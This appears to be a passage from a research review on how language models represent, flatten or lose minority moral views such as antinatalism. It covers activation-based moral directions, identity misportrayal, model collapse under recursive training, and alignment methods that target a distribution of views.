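Researchers can also look for moral content in a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. It used five categories of moral concern from moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

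For each category, they averaged the activations for about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The difference is a direction in activation space. Text about care, for example, should lie further along the care direction than other text. They tested this on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models. The weakest results were only modestly better than chance, and the researchers reported results from the network layer with the greatest separation, which makes them look stronger. Post-training made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, and all five directions less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. It changed the directions very little in Llama 3.1 70B.

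The researchers also pushed the activations along each direction while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the push, so the directions affect what a model says.

These results make it unlikely that base models lack these moral concepts or that post-training erases them. But a model can encode a concept without giving a minority position its due share of answers. The researchers chose how many scenarios to use for each category, so the method doesn't measure how common a concern was in the training text. A model could have a clear loyalty direction whether loyalty appeared in 1% of moral arguments or in 30%. The researchers also chose how strongly to steer the activations, so the resulting answers don't show a view's natural share either.

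A moral concern is also much broader than a moral position. Most people care about suffering, but few conclude that it is wrong to have children. A model could represent care well and still never produce the antinatalist argument. Similarly, a post defending a religious taboo and a post mocking it might both lie far along the sanctity direction.

### A view or a stereotype of it

A model that defends antinatalism when prompted may have learned the position from antinatalists or from people who wrote about them, and those versions could be quite different. A convincing recovery would have to reproduce the view as its holders understand it.

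Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested for a similar problem with demographic groups. People rarely state their identity when they write, so text that mentions a group may well come from outsiders. The researchers therefore expected a model playing a member of a group to sound like an outsider imitating one.

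The researchers recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. They measured whether the answers of four models from 2023 were closer to a group's own answers or to outsiders' imitations of them, using six measures of similarity based on wording, meaning and the position taken.

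When the question was about life as a member of the group, the models' answers as people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 combinations of model and measure, compared with 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. These combinations aren't independent, because the six measures use the same answers. On questions where identity was relevant but less central, such as immigration, the problem remained for people with impaired vision and non-binary people but was weaker for white people. One of GPT-4's answers about immigration as a person with impaired vision focused on being unable to see crowds at the border.

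Wang and colleagues got somewhat better results when they prompted the model with a name that suggested a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of a label such as "Black man". They suggest that this works because online text is more often linked to its author's name than to the author's group. So the same model can portray a group more or less authentically depending on how the prompt refers to that group.

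Stereotypes also appeared in Meister and colleagues' book questions. When told to answer as Democrats, the models chose "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. This fits the finding that post-trained models exaggerate the differences between groups. Showing the models some of the group's real answers greatly reduced the error, so prompting worked best when the prompt already included some of the information it was supposed to recover.

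It isn't clear how far this applies to moral minorities. People who defend a moral view in writing usually make clear that they hold it, whereas someone with impaired vision can write about immigration without mentioning their sight. That may make it easier for a model to learn a moral view from the people who hold it. But if a view has few defenders and many critics, most of the text that names it may come from the critics. The risk that a model gives the critics' account of the view is probably greatest when a prompt asks it to speak as a member of a named group, and smaller when the view comes up in answer to a neutral question.

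People who hold a view can best judge a recovered version of it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people to rate how well models' answers represented their views, but they tested ordinary answers, not attempts to recover missing views. Wang and colleagues' design would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could collect defences of antinatalism from antinatalists, from other people imitating them, and from base and post-trained models, then ask antinatalists to rate them all without knowing the source.

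If the base model's defences of antinatalism also read like outsiders' imitations, the training text would be the likely cause, and undoing post-training would recover only imitations. The training text could cause this even if the view's share of the text matched its share of the population. If the base model's defences satisfied antinatalists and the post-trained model's didn't, post-training would have distorted the view as well as making it rarer.

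## What each explanation means for training on human text and model outputs

When developers train models partly on earlier models' outputs, keeping human text in the mix can preserve a rare view only at the share it has in that text, which may differ from its share among people.

### How repetition thins out rare views

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers from a model, trains the next model on those answers alone, and repeats. If each model copies its training data exactly, the expected share of a view that starts at 4% stays at 4%. The actual share drifts by chance, though, and once it reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there. Because the expected share never changes, the view has a 96% chance of eventually disappearing and a 4% chance of becoming the only one left. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the same end point, a single surviving outcome, for training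 with no human data. By chance alone, reaching 0% or 100% would take more than 300 rounds on average, but low sampling temperatures and imperfect training speed this up.

Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 work on language models made this problem widely known. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished early collapse, when a model loses the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, when its outputs narrow overall. Minority moral views are at risk in the early stage, while the model still seems to work well. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists Gerstgrasser and colleagues' 2024 analysis of linear models among several proofs that mixing in human data reduces the damage.

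The amount of human text needed to preserve diversity seems to depend on the text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 rounds. In each round they fine-tuned a fresh small model on 4,000 posts from a growing pool, then added 4,000 new posts, some by the model and some by people. On one collection of tweets, diversity hardly changed when the model wrote a sixteenth of the new posts. It fell further at an eighth and a quarter, and the loss levelled off at about half. One collection of Reddit posts was also among the worst affected, while another lost little.

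They also ran the experiment on tweets by US senators, using a larger model to judge political lean. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing tweets gradually gave way to neutral ones, while the shares of moderate tweets stayed about the same. They didn't train the models on preferences between rounds, so views at the extremes can fade even when no one selects against them.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also strengthen a skew that is already in the text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on biographies it had generated, each continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one. After one round, its score on a general knowledge test had barely moved (42.1 to 42.0), but its score on a measure of social bias had risen from 0.51 to 0.65. A developer who checked only general ability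 would have missed this change. After five rounds, the bias score was 1.02. A separate measure compared how the model treated men and women when predicting occupations. That gap rose less steadily, and it ended close to where it started when the biographies were generated in another way.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. The ratio rises steeply as the rarest outcome gets rarer. If that outcome has a 4% share, with no training error and a sampling temperature of 1, the formula gives more than 1,250 human examples per synthetic one. That ratio is sufficient but may be far higher than necessary, so lower ratios needn't lead to collapse. More importantly here, the paper defines human data as anything drawn from a fixed external distribution, so the guarantee would apply equally to text that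 badly under-represents a view.

### Where the share settles

In the invented example, 10% of people hold a view that fills 4% of the relevant text. Suppose each round's training mix is 30% human text and 70% model outputs, and that selection leaves only one in twenty of the outputs expressing the view. The selection could be a filter, users choosing which answers to post, or post-training that makes the model give the view a twentieth as often. If the view's share of one round's mix is s, its share of the next is

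0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × s/20

The share s levels off at 0.3 × 0.04 / (1 − 0.7/20), or about 1.2%, which it reaches within two rounds. With no human text, it would fall from 4% to 0.2%, then 0.01%, then 0.0005%.

| View's share of the human text | Selection of model outputs | Share of the mix settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | One in twenty survives | 1.2% |
| 4% | Neutral | 4% |
| 10% | One in twenty survives | 3.1% |
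| 10% | Neutral | 10% |

Making the selection neutral restores the view only to its share of the text. Reweighting the text to match the population, without changing the selection, leaves the view at less than a third of its share among people. If the selection comes from post-training, users see even less of the view than the table shows. The finished assistant gives the view a twentieth as often as it appears in the mix, or in 0.06% of answers in the first row and 0.16% in the third.

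Adding more human text of the same kind could never raise the view's share above 4%. If human text made up 90% of the mix, the view would reach 3.6%. To reach 10% without a change in the mix or the selection, the view would have to fill about 32% of the human text. The calculation also assumes that the developer can tell which text is human. If half of the supposedly human text were model output that had gone through the same selection, the view would settle at 0.6%.

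*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes keeping all the data from earlier rounds as more stable than replacing it. Keeping it slows the decline in minority views' share, but doesn't change where that share settles if every round adds the same mix.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a general version of this process, in which people pick their favourite from several outputs. Without this selection, training is stable near the model that best fits the human data, as long as that fit is close enough. Selection moves even a model that matches the human distribution away from it, though the human data still limits how far.

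They also show that selection over many rounds resembles reward training. With no human data and a very large pool of candidates, n rounds of selection have the same effect as reward training with β = n. If people preferred the majority's answer by 60 to 40, ten rounds would cut a minority view's share from 4% to 0.07%. With the same preference but 30% human text in the training data, the share would level off at about 2.3%. Human text therefore protects minority views well against mild selection, but much less against severe selection.

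There is some evidence that both kinds of skew can persist in a real system. In *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models*, Walker and Timoneda (2024) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers about sensitive political topics in languages from countries with contrasting attitudes. GPT-4's answers were significantly more liberal, which they attribute to OpenAI's filtering, but the differences between languages remained. They conclude that filtering adds new biases without removing those from the training text. Comparing finished models can't establish the cause, but we would expect this result from the calculation.

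### Three kinds of human data

A developer who keeps "human data" may be keeping raw text, demonstrations or preference labels, and each affects a view's share of a model's answers differently. Raw text comes from whoever publishes, and it sets the share a base model starts from. Demonstrations, the example answers in SFT, set the share directly on the prompts they cover. Preference labels determine only how strongly training selects among the answers a model already gives.

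These sources can be skewed by different amounts, as Ceron and colleagues' counts of political documents showed. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that developers increasingly outsource labelling or concentrate it in a few places, which can introduce cultural biases unrelated to who writes online.

Recruiting representative raters would not make the selection neutral, because reward training at β = 1 would still divide the view's odds by nine each round. If the view still made up 4% of the text, it would settle at about 1.3%, only slightly above the 1.2% under the harsher selection.

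### Repairing the text

If corpus skew is the main cause, the obvious remedy is to change the text. Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more data from the target population or training on its survey answers, though they doubt whether training on survey answers would carry over to new questions. In the example, a developer could raise the view's share from 4% to 10% by counting each document that expresses it about 2.7 times.

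Reweighting is easy, but it adds no new arguments or authors. If a handful of people wrote most of the defences of antinatalism in a corpus, reweighting would mostly give their writing more weight. Collecting new writing takes more work but could bring in people who seldom publish. The form of the writing may also matter. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, the properties of the human text from one source had little influence on how quality and diversity changed in the others. They didn't measure moral views, but adding essays might similarly have little effect on a view's share in conversation.

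A view can also keep its share of a model's outputs while its content changes. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained a small image generator with a fixed quota of real images in every round, adding noise to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other images as bags. Images of clothing are very different from moral views, but a count of "antinatalist" answers could hide a similar change if complaints about overpopulation replaced the argument that nobody can consent to being born.

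### Choosing the mix of views

If post-training is the main cause, a developer can change how post-training selects outputs. Falahati and colleagues study a process that picks one of two preferences at random each time and uses it to choose among the model's outputs. When the preferences favour clearly different answers, each view's long-run share approaches the fraction of the time its preference is used. A view whose preference is used 10% of the time would therefore stay near 10%, even without human text.

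The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because their preference may also give some support to the majority's answers. For a group of 10%, it holds only if the group's preference favours its own view's answers by a factor of more than about 10, and for a group of 1%, by more than about 100. Under the proof's assumptions, answers that neither preference favours disappear, so a view survives only if someone includes a preference that supports it.

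Dierking and colleagues let the developer set the shares directly. They add a third term to the objective for reward training:

average of r(y) under q − (1/β) × KL(q, p) − (1/η) × KL(v, t)

As before, p is the starting model and q is the trained one. The share of the trained model's answers that express each view is v, and the target shares are t. A smaller η (eta) keeps the model closer to the target. The developer can choose the target shares independently of the reward, whereas preference matching takes its shares from the raters' preferences.

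They prove that the optimum changes only how often each view appears. Among the answers expressing any one view, the proportions are the same as under ordinary reward training. The view's new share is proportional to

(share under ordinary reward training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, where α = β/(β + η)

In the example, ordinary training leaves the view at 0.2%. If the target were 10%, the view would end at 1.5% with β = η, and at 9.6% with β = 100 and η = 1, the weights used in the paper's experiments.

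Their practical version is stance-distribution matching. One judge model identifies prompts where the views would lead to different answers, and another rates each answer's stance on a seven-point scale. An answer earns extra reward if its stance is rarer among recent answers than in the target distribution, and loses reward if its stance is more common.

The two runs reported so far used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each run rewarded one side of a cultural value and set a target mix of answers for a different value. In the first, the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of default choices, while the KL divergence from the target on the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Most of the second improvement came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%, because the target gave them no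 share. A badly chosen target could therefore penalise even-handed answers.

The method pools answers across prompts, so a model could meet a 10% target by always defending a view on one question in ten and never on the others. Rare views would also seldom earn the extra reward, since each update used 64 answers and a view found in 0.2% of answers would be missing from about 88% of batches. Dierking and colleagues tested values with two common sides, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a rare view.

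Even a perfect result in post-training would not fully restore the view in later rounds. If the view's share were 10% in model outputs and still 4% in the human text, the mix would settle at 8.2%. The human text would then be keeping the view below its share among people.

### A test that could not detect the loss

*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, seems at first to suggest that such methods are unnecessary. It compares methods that maximise reward with one that matches a distribution, using moral dilemmas and questions about ethical theories from a benchmark called MoReBench. What appears to be an earlier version, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, gives these scores for a single answer:

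| Method | Qwen, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, dilemmas | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL (distribution matching) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

DAPO, which maximises reward, did best in every column. But FlowRL, which matches a distribution, beat the other three reward-maximising methods in three of the four columns, and DAPO led PPO by more than it led FlowRL in every column. The details of each algorithm may matter more than whether it matches a distribution.

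The scores also can't show whether a minority view disappeared. A judge model scored each answer separately against human-written criteria, adding credit for desirable features and subtracting it for undesirable ones. A model that always made the same recommendation could therefore score as well as one whose answers covered several defensible positions. FlowRL is designed to leave some probability on lower-scoring answers, which partly explains a lower average.

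FlowRL wouldn't necessarily restore a minority view either, because it matches a distribution based on the scores, not on people's opinions. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities for praising a substandard dress. All six sample answers, two of them from FlowRL, recommended an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. The ICML paper says its results don't make diversity unimportant, and it limits its conclusion to current rewards of this kind.

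### Which mix to aim for

All these remedies need a target for how often a model should express a view, and Dierking and colleagues leave that choice to future work. The target could be the view's share of the population. This suits a model that simulates survey respondents, but it is an odd rule for advice, since nine out of ten people who asked the question in the example would get an answer that leaves the view out. Sorensen and colleagues add that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious reference population, and that for many open questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

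Another option is to cover every reasonable view in each answer. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train small models to do this by rewarding each answer for the fraction of listed reference views it includes. A view held by 1% of people counts as much as one held by 60%, which helps minorities but risks false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. The list of reference views can also be skewed. In Fu and colleagues' data, a model generated the views before people reviewed them, so a view the model rarely gave could be missing from the list.

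A developer could also reject both and accept a narrow default, if users can override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. For this purpose, even 1.2% of a large training mix probably gives a model enough examples to learn a view, so keeping the model steerable in post-training would matter more than correcting the text. But people can only ask for views they have heard of, so someone who has never come across antinatalism won't ask for an antinatalist answer.

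Some minority views are also harmful, such as the belief that certain ethnic groups deserve fewer rights. A strict population target would have an assistant argue for that belief as often as people hold it. Requiring a minimum level of support would exclude it in some societies but not in others, and could exclude antinatalism too. Developers can't tell how harmful a view is from how common it is, so they have to judge its content. They could still include harmful views in the training text, so that a model can recognise and answer them, without giving them a share of its default answers. Selecting for familiar or popular answers can suppress harmful views and merely unusual ones equally.
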